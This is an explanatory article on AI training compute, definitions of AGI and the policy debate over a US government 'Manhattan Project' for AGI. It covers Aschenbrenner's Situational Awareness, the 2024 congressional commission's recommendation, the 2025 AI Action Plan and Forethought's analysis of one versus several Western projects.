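# Compute growth, the race to AGI and the case for a national project

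## Training compute, AGI and what a national project means

Companies build the strongest AI systems by running a learning procedure over huge amounts of text and other data, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers call the total arithmetic in this process training compute. It has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, and some forecasters expect it to grow by several more factors of ten within a few years. Some people conclude from this that the United States and China are in a race, or soon will be, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some add that the American effort should be a government project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation,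 according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Other writers accept the growth figures but reject the claim that there is a race, the proposal for a government project, or both.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training a large model takes so many that people write the totals in powers of ten: 1e25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. When the hardware is known, the total is a product of four things:

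training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Manufacturers state a chip's speed as a theoretical peak in FLOP per second. The H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry standard in 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 1e15 in the number format most common in training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists Colossus, the 200,000-chip system built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2e20 FLOP per second, which is also 1e15 per chip. Real training runs well below the peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for results from other chips. The fraction of the peak that they reach is called utilisation. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's widely used database of AI models, puts utilisation at 30–50% for large runs.

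A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 1e20 operations per second at peak, or 4e19 at 40% utilisation. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, so this run would be about sixteen times larger. Perfect utilisation would multiply the total by only 2.5, and a run that lasted several years would end on outdated chips. Large increases therefore have to come from more chips and better ones.

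A second method estimates training compute from the model's design. For every token, or word fragment, that the model reads, each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes part in about two operations, then about four more in the correction step that follows. Total training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's figure of 3.8e25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

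Many published totals are much rougher than this. The GPT-4 figure rests on second-hand reports, and Epoch AI's documentation uses it to illustrate the loosest class of estimate, whose 90% range runs from about 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times it. For some models whose developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors this large could account for an apparent twofold difference in compute between two undisclosed models, but not a thousandfold one.

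This is one reason people in the field talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI raised training compute by about two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, with each numbered GPT generation until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

Raw operations also leave out improvements in method. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a run of 1e26 FLOP does what previously took 3e26, and analysts credit it with 3e26 FLOP of "effective compute". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls this a better proxy for capability than raw compute. She notes that companies' safety frameworks called for repeating tests for dangerous abilities at every doubling of effective compute for OpenAI, every fourfold increase for Anthropic and every sixfold increase for Google DeepMind. The algorithmic gain can't be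 measured directly and depends on the task and the older method chosen for comparison, so two forecasts of effective compute can differ even when they assume the same number of chips.

### Chips and gigawatts

Companies own chips of several makes and generations, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. In 2026 Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The conversion accounts only for speed, so chips with slow links between them can have the same total as a well-connected cluster (a large set of chips that can work on one training run) but be far less useful for training.

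Builders and forecasters often give a cluster's size in gigawatts instead. An H100 draws 700 watts, but a server holding eight of them draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 8%, bringing the total to almost 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The 100,000 chips in the example therefore need about 140 megawatts, and a gigawatt would run about 725,000 chips. Electricity is a natural measure because a site cannot run more chips than its power supply allows, and because outsiders can often learn a site's power capacity before they learn what hardware it contains. Epoch AI sometimes estimates the computing speed of such sites from their power alone.

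The amount of compute a gigawatt can power has grown, though. Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems' computing speed per watt rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a gigawatt site would be about four times as fast as one built five years earlier.

### Training, experiments and running models

A company with a large stock of chips divides them among experiments, final training runs and inference, which means running finished models for users. Experiments include small trial runs, generating artificial training data and general research. The final training run, which produces the released model, may take a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Inference cost OpenAI a further $1.8 billion, according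 to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

Forecasts often confuse these quantities. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, but this does not mean a $50 billion training run. OpenAI also could not train a model on all of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, because at the end of 2025 it was using 10–15% of the global supply for all purposes. Better forecasts estimate each use of compute separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for generating synthetic data, with smaller shares for training runs and outside customers.

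This distinction affects what it means to be ahead in a race to AGI. A country's total stock of chips limits how much research it can do and how many copies of a model it can run. The size of its largest cluster, or of several linked clusters, limits the largest model it can train. A country can be ahead on one and behind on the other. Epoch AI also points out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns what works could repeat the final training run for a fraction of the leader's cost.

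### Why developers expected more compute to help

The expectation came from measurements that researchers call scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models and tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell as a power law as model size, data and compute grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In its simplest form the law is L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. With α at 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, ten times the compute removes only 11% of that excess and a hundred times removes 21%. Because the improvement is predictable, a developer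 can train small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model and not a theorem, since the slope can differ from one regime to another. The law also predicts only loss. Inferring from loss whether a model can write software or plan a military operation relies on the record of past models.

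### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ so much that whether it exists depends on which one is used. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", one of several rival definitions listed in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models using adapted human intelligence tests in ten areas, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The congressional commission sets a far higher bar, requiring AGI to be at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

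Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about later models, but the disagreement among the definitions does not depend on the date. He also cites a survey in which experts put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but on full automation of labour only by 2116, a 69-year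 gap between two descriptions that sound nearly alike.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. Much of the argument about a race is about superintelligence, and AGI matters mainly as a step towards it. AGI could lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. People who expect this will think reaching AGI a few months before rivals would be very valuable, while others may see AGI as one more important technology that several countries will have.

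### Degrees of government involvement

"National project" is as elastic as "AGI". Governments can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees:

- Subsidy and permits. The state makes data centres, power plants and chip factories cheaper or quicker to build. Companies decide what to train.
- Procurement. Agencies buy models and services, and as large customers they influence what developers make, for instance versions for classified networks.
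- Regulation. The state requires reports, tests or security measures, or a licence. President Biden's order of 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, had developers notify the government of plans to train models with more than 1e26 FLOP, a line that the 100,000-chip run above would cross.
- A contractor consortium. The government sets the goal and pays several companies to pursue it together, while they remain private.
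- Pooled compute. The government brings chips from several companies into one programme.
- Full nationalisation. The state owns the developers and their models.

A government can combine these steps and need not take them in order. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the option of the state building its own project from scratch alongside the private ones.

Ownership is a poor guide to who controls AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the 1950 Defense Production Act might let a president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies to them. If the government's project took enough of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though shareholders would still own every company. It is contested whether the law allows this, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing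 Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) also treats control as the central question, specifically who decides when a model may be released. It sketches an American path from visibility (reporting and testing), through conditional permission (a government say over some training runs and releases) and operational integration (classified versions, priority access to chips and power), to seizure as a last resort.

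For the large version of the idea, the clearest definition comes from Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. They give an "AI Manhattan Project" three features:

1. The US government starts it.
2. It consolidates private AI resources, such as compute.
3. Total investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

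The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo at 0.8%, about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume political support for a national AI project in order to ask what is physically possible, and they leave open how secret it would be and how far it would rely on private firms. They estimate that it could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. Their figures suggest that the amount of money is the least distinctive feature of such a project, because projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers forward gave around $230 billion a year in hardware spending without one. A national project differs more in that the state starts it and that resources now divided among rivals go to a single effort.

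People who share these concepts still fall into four camps. The first wants the United States to race to AGI through a government project. The second also wants it to win, but through competing companies that the government helps without taking them over. The third opposes racing because it thinks the race itself is the danger, whoever runs it. The fourth denies that there is a race of this kind to win.

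## The case for racing through a government project

The fullest argument for a government race to AGI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay of about 160 pages that he published in June of that year, after leaving OpenAI. It covers a lot of ground, but the part that ends in a government project rests on five claims:

1. Compute and algorithms are improving fast enough to make AGI plausible by 2027.
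2. The largest training clusters will grow about tenfold every two years, reaching 100 gigawatts and more than $1 trillion around 2030.
3. The money for this exists, and the United States can supply the power.
4. Superintelligence would follow soon after AGI and would decide any military contest, and China could still get there first.
5. The US government will therefore take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028.

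The conclusion depends much more on judgements about war and government than on the claims about growth, money and power, which are mostly arithmetic that anyone can check.

### AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner calls his method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He estimates that training compute grows about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold, and that better algorithms add about as much again. Together, these raise effective compute roughly tenfold a year. He expects a total gain of about 100,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4, through the end of 2027.

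Those numbers don't quite fit together as he states them, because growing tenfold a year gives a 10,000-fold increase in four years and takes five to reach 100,000-fold. But GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a little over five years before the end of 2027, so the total is about right if the count starts there.

He estimates what such a gain would bring by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4. GPT-2, from 2019, could string together a few plausible sentences, and he likens it to a preschooler. GPT-4, which wrote working code and beat most high-school students on standard exams, he likens to a smart high-schooler. Another jump of that size, he argues, would produce models as capable as people with doctorates. He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools and fixing the obvious things that hold it back, so that a chatbot becomes more like a remote employee. His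 threshold is a model that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, because such a model could speed up AI research itself. He calls this "strikingly plausible" by 2027, which is weaker than predicting that it will happen.

His best evidence is the sceptics' poor record of predicting AI progress. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. The benchmark's creators doubted that larger models would be enough, and professional forecasters expected slow progress. The best models reached 50% within about a year and passed 90% by the time he wrote. This is a good reason to expect test scores to keep rising, but a weaker reason to think that a model with excellent scores can do a researcher's job. He admits that comparing models with people at different ages is flawed. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines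 and National Security* that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

If training compute keeps growing at this pace, somebody has to build the machines. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and extends the trend to the end of the decade:

| Year | Size relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable with |
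|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | ~10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | 10 | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | ~100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | 100 | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | 1,000 | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| ~2030 | 10,000 | ~100 million | over $1 trillion | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

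The top row comes from public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s. An H100 is two to three times as fast as an A100, so that is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At $1 per A100-hour for two to three years, the cluster cost roughly $500 million. The often-quoted figure of $100 million for GPT-4 covers only a few months' rent. Aschenbrenner points out that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that a developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs.

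His starting figures work out at $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so 100 million of them would cost $5 trillion at the 2022 price. To bring this down to about $1 trillion, he assumes that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by about 35% a year, or sixfold between 2024 and 2030. But the past growth he cites is less than tenfold in a decade, or under 26% a year, and he expects it to slow. The inconsistency doesn't matter much, because at 26% a year the total would be about $1.25 trillion.

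Aschenbrenner's treatment of power makes a bigger difference. He counts one kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row, which assumes that chips never get more efficient. At the 1.34-fold yearly improvement that Pilz and colleagues measured, starting from 1.4 kilowatts per chip in 2024, the 2030 cluster would need about 24 gigawatts instead of 100. Aschenbrenner thinks most of the easy efficiency gains are gone, and that companies would respond to a breakthrough by building clusters with more compute and the same power. The power column is therefore partly a guess about how much companies will want to build, and a cluster with ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4's may not physically require 100 gigawatts.

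Training clusters are also only part of the spending. He guesses that worldwide investment in AI will double every year, with much of it going to inference:

| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as share of US electricity production | Chips, as share of TSMC's current leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
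| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times current capacity |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The electricity column compares the whole world's AI demand with American production, but he doesn't expect all of that demand to fall on the United States.

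### Paying for it

Aschenbrenner argues that companies will keep investing as long as each round pays off. OpenAI's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. If revenue kept doubling every six months, a large technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He suggests this could happen if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, which would bring in about $140 billion a year. White-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so a system that eventually took over even a fraction of their work would cover the cost of a trillion-dollar cluster.

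He then asks whether $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US GDP, would be unprecedented, and compares it with other large buildouts:

- The Manhattan and Apollo programmes, which he puts at 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. (Berg and Ho have Apollo at 0.8%.)
- Telecoms companies, which invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money in internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001.
- British railway investors, who between 1841 and 1850 put in about 40% of a year's GDP, equivalent to $11 trillion over a decade for the United States today.
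- China, which has spent over 40% of its GDP on investment of all kinds for two decades.
- Wartime borrowing. Britain and Japan each borrowed more than 100% of GDP in the Second World War, and the United States more than 60%.

These comparisons support the 2027 figure fairly well. The railways took about 4% of British GDP a year, a little more than that figure requires. The comparisons don't support $8 trillion in 2030, which is nearly 30% of current US GDP, even if other countries paid for part of it. Only total war and China's entire investment budget come close. Aschenbrenner more or less concedes this in a note, where he says that spending above $10 trillion a year becomes plausible if AGI has substantially raised economic growth. The later rows of his investment table therefore depend on AI having already succeeded.

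He also has a financial stake in the forecast. He ends the chapter with an aside to investors that markets haven't fully priced in the boom, and he later founded Situational Awareness LP, an AI-focused investment fund that came to manage over $1.5 billion. This is some reason for caution about the claims that rest on his judgement, though not about his arithmetic, which anyone can redo.

### Powering it

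Aschenbrenner considers electricity the tightest limit on supply. American generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. His solution is natural gas, and he works through it in some detail:

- The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That would run just under 150 gigawatts of ordinary generators, or 250 gigawatts of more efficient combined-cycle plants.
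- A new well yields about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, and he says that 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new wells.
- One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them in ten months. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs when he wrote and about 80 in 2019, so there was room to add them.
- Gas plants cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 gigawatts, and builders can finish a combined-cycle plant in about two years.

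His own figures imply more drilling than this. A hundred gigawatts needs 14.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day in combined-cycle plants and 24 billion in ordinary generators, which means 1,440 to 2,400 wells and 12 to 20 months of work for 40 rigs. He also says that two new wells a month would make up for exhausted ones. If each well yields 20 billion cubic feet over its life, replacing them would take 22 to 36 new wells a month, enough to occupy seven to twelve rigs instead of one. Neither mistake defeats the argument, since the region supported 80 rigs in 2019. But he acknowledges that making enough turbines is harder than supplying the gas, and says only that it is doable.

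He is less worried about chips. A year of TSMC's leading-edge output could fill the trillion-dollar cluster if every chip went there. Meeting total AI demand in 2030 would take several times that capacity, which would require dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, plus a similar expansion in memory and in the packaging that connects memory to processors.

He thinks the obstacles are mostly political: slow permits, environmental review, utility regulation and the climate commitments of both government and technology companies. If these obstacles remain, he argues, developers will build in the Gulf monarchies, which offer money and electricity. He considers this dangerous because a host government could steal a model's weights or seize the data centre. He compares buying chips from abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, but putting the data centre abroad to building and storing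 nuclear bombs there.

### Superintelligence and China

Aschenbrenner means the comparison with bombs literally. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on military competition, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology that let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in 1991, when 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks the leading country could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding submarines that no current sensor can detect. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough.

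He concedes that China was behind in 2024. Its best models matched those of second-tier American developers, and some copied American designs. But he thinks China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

Chinese factories could already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, the generation Nvidia used for the A100, though Huawei's version delivered a half to a third as much performance per dollar. He argues that even much more expensive production would add proportionally far less to a data centre's total cost, because manufacturing accounts for under a fifth of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips for only 50–60% of that total. China had also built about as much new electricity generating capacity in ten years as the United States has altogether.

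American developers would still lead in methods, and he thinks that lead could soon help as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, which is why he is so concerned about theft. He disagrees with those who say stolen secrets are useless without the tacit know-how of the engineers who developed them. Chinese engineers, he argues, already know how to run large training jobs, and somebody could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long call. Stealing the weights would be even quicker, because the thief would have a finished model and could immediately use it for AI research.

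Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know whether China intends to do any of this. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party wakes up to AGI, but recommends planning for an all-out Chinese effort anyway. The strength of this precautionary argument depends on how likely such an effort is and whether American preparations would help bring it about. He doesn't weigh the second possibility because he expects progress in AI itself to alert Beijing.

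He also doesn't expect a treaty to remove the danger. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable, he argues, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. An agreement to hold back AGI would be more like an agreement to keep no warheads, because whoever broke it first could overwhelm everyone else. He thinks a lead is the only realistic source of safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would leave no time to pause. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation.

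### The Project

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that a government AGI effort will be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, a period that is only now beginning. He stresses that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the government will step in whether or not anyone thinks it should.

He bases this on two episodes in which Washington ignored a threat and then reacted on a huge scale. In late February 2020 few officials took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt. The government set up a uranium committee, which took months to give Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. When British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was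 inevitable, the committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began that December.

He expects AI to follow the same course, with each new generation of models persuading more scientists and officials until an alarming demonstration or a spy scandal prompts the government to act. The two episodes show that the American government can move abruptly after a long delay. But he chose two threats to which it eventually responded, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails to respond, or of how much control it takes when it does respond.

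He envisions an arrangement less drastic than nationalisation, and compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud providers, AI developers and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the companies would agree more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to merge their efforts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials, to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president didn't know about. Companies could sell civilian applications once the dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707.

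Despite its disclaimer, the chapter also contains a good deal of advocacy. It gives four reasons for thinking that a government project is the best of some bad options.

One argument is about who should be in command. He thinks that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should control it. Courts, elections and the professional norms of the armed forces have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He thinks trusting private executives with military power is more radical than a government project, though people tend to see it the other way around.

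He considers security almost a sufficient reason by itself, because whoever steals the weights gains every other advantage too. In his view, no private company can hold off a determined Chinese intelligence service. Doing so would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in sealed facilities and physical protection of the data centres, and only a government can provide much of this.

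He also argues that competing companies won't slow down when safety requires it. A company that pauses to investigate a worrying test result loses ground to its domestic rivals, so the country can't use its lead to proceed carefully, whereas a merged project with one chain of command could. He rejects regulation as the alternative because he expects a year more like a war than a standards process, in which the situation changes every week and decisions rest on ambiguous data.

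Finally, only a government can defend the country and negotiate with others. It would have to use the new systems to protect infrastructure against hacking, prepare for new weapons and keep superintelligence from hostile states. He proposes a close alliance of democracies, modelled on the secret Quebec Agreement by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work. Other countries would receive the civilian benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, an arrangement modelled on Atoms for Peace.

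### Which premises carry the conclusion

Some of these claims could be wrong without weakening the conclusion much. The essay's most memorable forecast is the 100-gigawatt cluster, but Aschenbrenner thinks it "pretty likely" that AGI will need a cluster costing $100 billion or less. His case for a government project would be nearly as strong if clusters stopped growing in 2028 and no extra wells were drilled in Pennsylvania.

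The speed of AI development matters much more. Aschenbrenner grants that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so someone who expects a gradual transition has reason to prefer regulating companies over a wartime programme.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on the claim that a short lead decides everything. This is why he treats AGI as a weapon and thinks any treaty would collapse. A reader who rejects the claim can accept every number in his tables and still see no need for a race. Accepting it doesn't establish that need either, because the great powers might prefer an agreement to a contest that each could lose. The critique *Against Aschenbrenner* faults him for not adequately considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international collaboration.

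Even if the United States must race, the government needs to run the effort only if private companies can't do it safely. Security alone doesn't quite show that they can't, because the state could vet staff, share intelligence and guard data centres for companies that remained separate. The stronger reason for a merger is that it leaves one decision-maker who can slow down without losing to a domestic rival. But this only helps if the people in charge use the lead for caution, and he admits that they may not be up to it. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, calls its competence perhaps the most important open question, and says that hardly anyone has worked on it.

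### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission backed the idea. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its ten key recommendations. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations as a whole.

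The commission proposed two specific steps. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority for allocating defence supplies, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Both steps leave the companies private, so despite its name the proposal is closer to the contractor arrangement Aschenbrenner describes than to the original Manhattan Project. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission emphasised public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy.

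Its reasoning is much shorter than Aschenbrenner's and doesn't depend on his dates. The chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* starts from the premise that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power and gain economically for decades. The commissioners found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, but that China was advancing rapidly, had shown some ability to work around export controls, and was developing AI for autonomous vehicles, military decision-making and what they call cognitive warfare. They concluded that Chinese progress threatened American military leadership and might erode deterrence in the Pacific.

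This is a reason to want to stay ahead, but it gives little reason to think a state programme would keep the lead better than the companies that had built it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing toward AGI", a remark quoted in the newsletter The Deep View. The commission's key findings on AI describe Chinese investment in chips, cloud services, models and data, with "mixed success", but identify no Chinese programme to build AGI. When the chairman, Robin Cleveland, presented the report's economic findings in her *Opening Statement* (2024), she discussed export controls, investment reviews and coordination with partners but did not mention the proposed AGI programme.

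People who have since taken up the idea disagree about which model to copy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) extends Aschenbrenner's security argument by claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also want the United States to lead in AGI through a very large national effort. But they think the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model and prefer Apollo, which they describe as an initiative of the whole society.

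## The case for racing through competing companies

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI would leave the work to several private companies. They think the government should clear obstacles, buy the products and watch for dangers, but not merge the developers or choose what they train. The Trump administration adopted this position in July 2025, eight months after the congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project.

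### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover and compares the contest with the space race. The comparison is slightly awkward, because the United States won the space race with a government programme, whereas under the plan the private sector would lead.

In the plan's introduction, its three signatories argue that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They don't mention AGI there. One of them, the White House adviser David Sacks, told reporters that winning the race takes the biggest ecosystem, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025).

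If the goal is to have the largest AI ecosystem, it makes sense to rely on companies. An ecosystem includes chips, models, applications and paying customers, and a secret laboratory adds little to it until it starts selling something. The White House also thinks the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by large organisations, especially in fields such as healthcare, rather than a shortage of good models. Competing sellers have a reason to speed up adoption. But the introduction gives no argument for its claim that the largest ecosystem brings military benefits, and someone who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence would say that market share is the wrong measure.

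AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the recommendations, shows what the state would do:

- As promoter, it would look for regulations to remove, exempt some data-centre work from environmental review and open federal land for construction. It would also help companies export complete packages of chips, models and applications to allies.
- As customer, it would give frontier models to every federal employee whose work could benefit, and let agencies choose among several suppliers. The Defense Department would sign agreements giving it priority access to computing power in a national emergency.
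- As overseer, it would develop ways to evaluate models, help developers guard against spies and disloyal staff, and fund research into how models work. The authors admit that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output.

The overseer's job is the least developed of these. It consists largely of standards, research and cooperation with developers, and the same plan orders a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations to make sure they don't unduly burden AI innovation.

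The plan also supports open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House wants American open models to become a global standard, and leaves each developer free to decide whether to publish. Aschenbrenner wants the state to guard model weights like nuclear secrets. The two camps disagree about what AI is as much as about who should build it, because publishing weights is sensible if AI is a product that spreads American influence but reckless if the weights are a decisive weapon.

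*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports a more political argument from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. That is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it would support a government project just as well as a private one.

It is also a convenient belief for the head of an AI company. OpenAI has argued that certain rules, such as those on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in its race with China. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, this way of talking insulates companies from regulation by making calls for accountability look like attacks on the national interest, and helps make the companies too strategically important to fail. A convenient argument can still be correct, but an argument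 from people who don't sell AI models would be better.

### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a case for competing companies in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect the US government to work closely with AGI developers whether there is one project or several, and ask what would change if there were only one.

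Most obviously, a national project would stop western developers racing each other. Hadshar and Davidson think this gain is real but smaller than it looks, because teams inside a single project may still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or try to win customers who want safer products. That last incentive works only if customers can tell which products are safer.

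The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A large lead allows the leader to slow down, so speeding up the American effort could reduce the pressure to race later. Pooling the companies' chips should speed it up. Aschenbrenner assumes that effective compute grows tenfold every year. At that pace, giving the leading project five times as much compute would be a one-off gain of about eight months, and a badly managed merger could use up most of that time.

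Forethought lists other things that could shrink the gain. A merged project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might respond by centralising its own effort, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan. And if the government had justified the project by the need to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a bigger lead. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead mainly because it would give time for caution.

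Security, which looks at first like the best argument for a single national project, may not favour one. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government expertise to protect them with, but it would be a more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than all the companies it replaced, it might have more employees and buildings for spies to get in through. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. The paper concludes that centralisation would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

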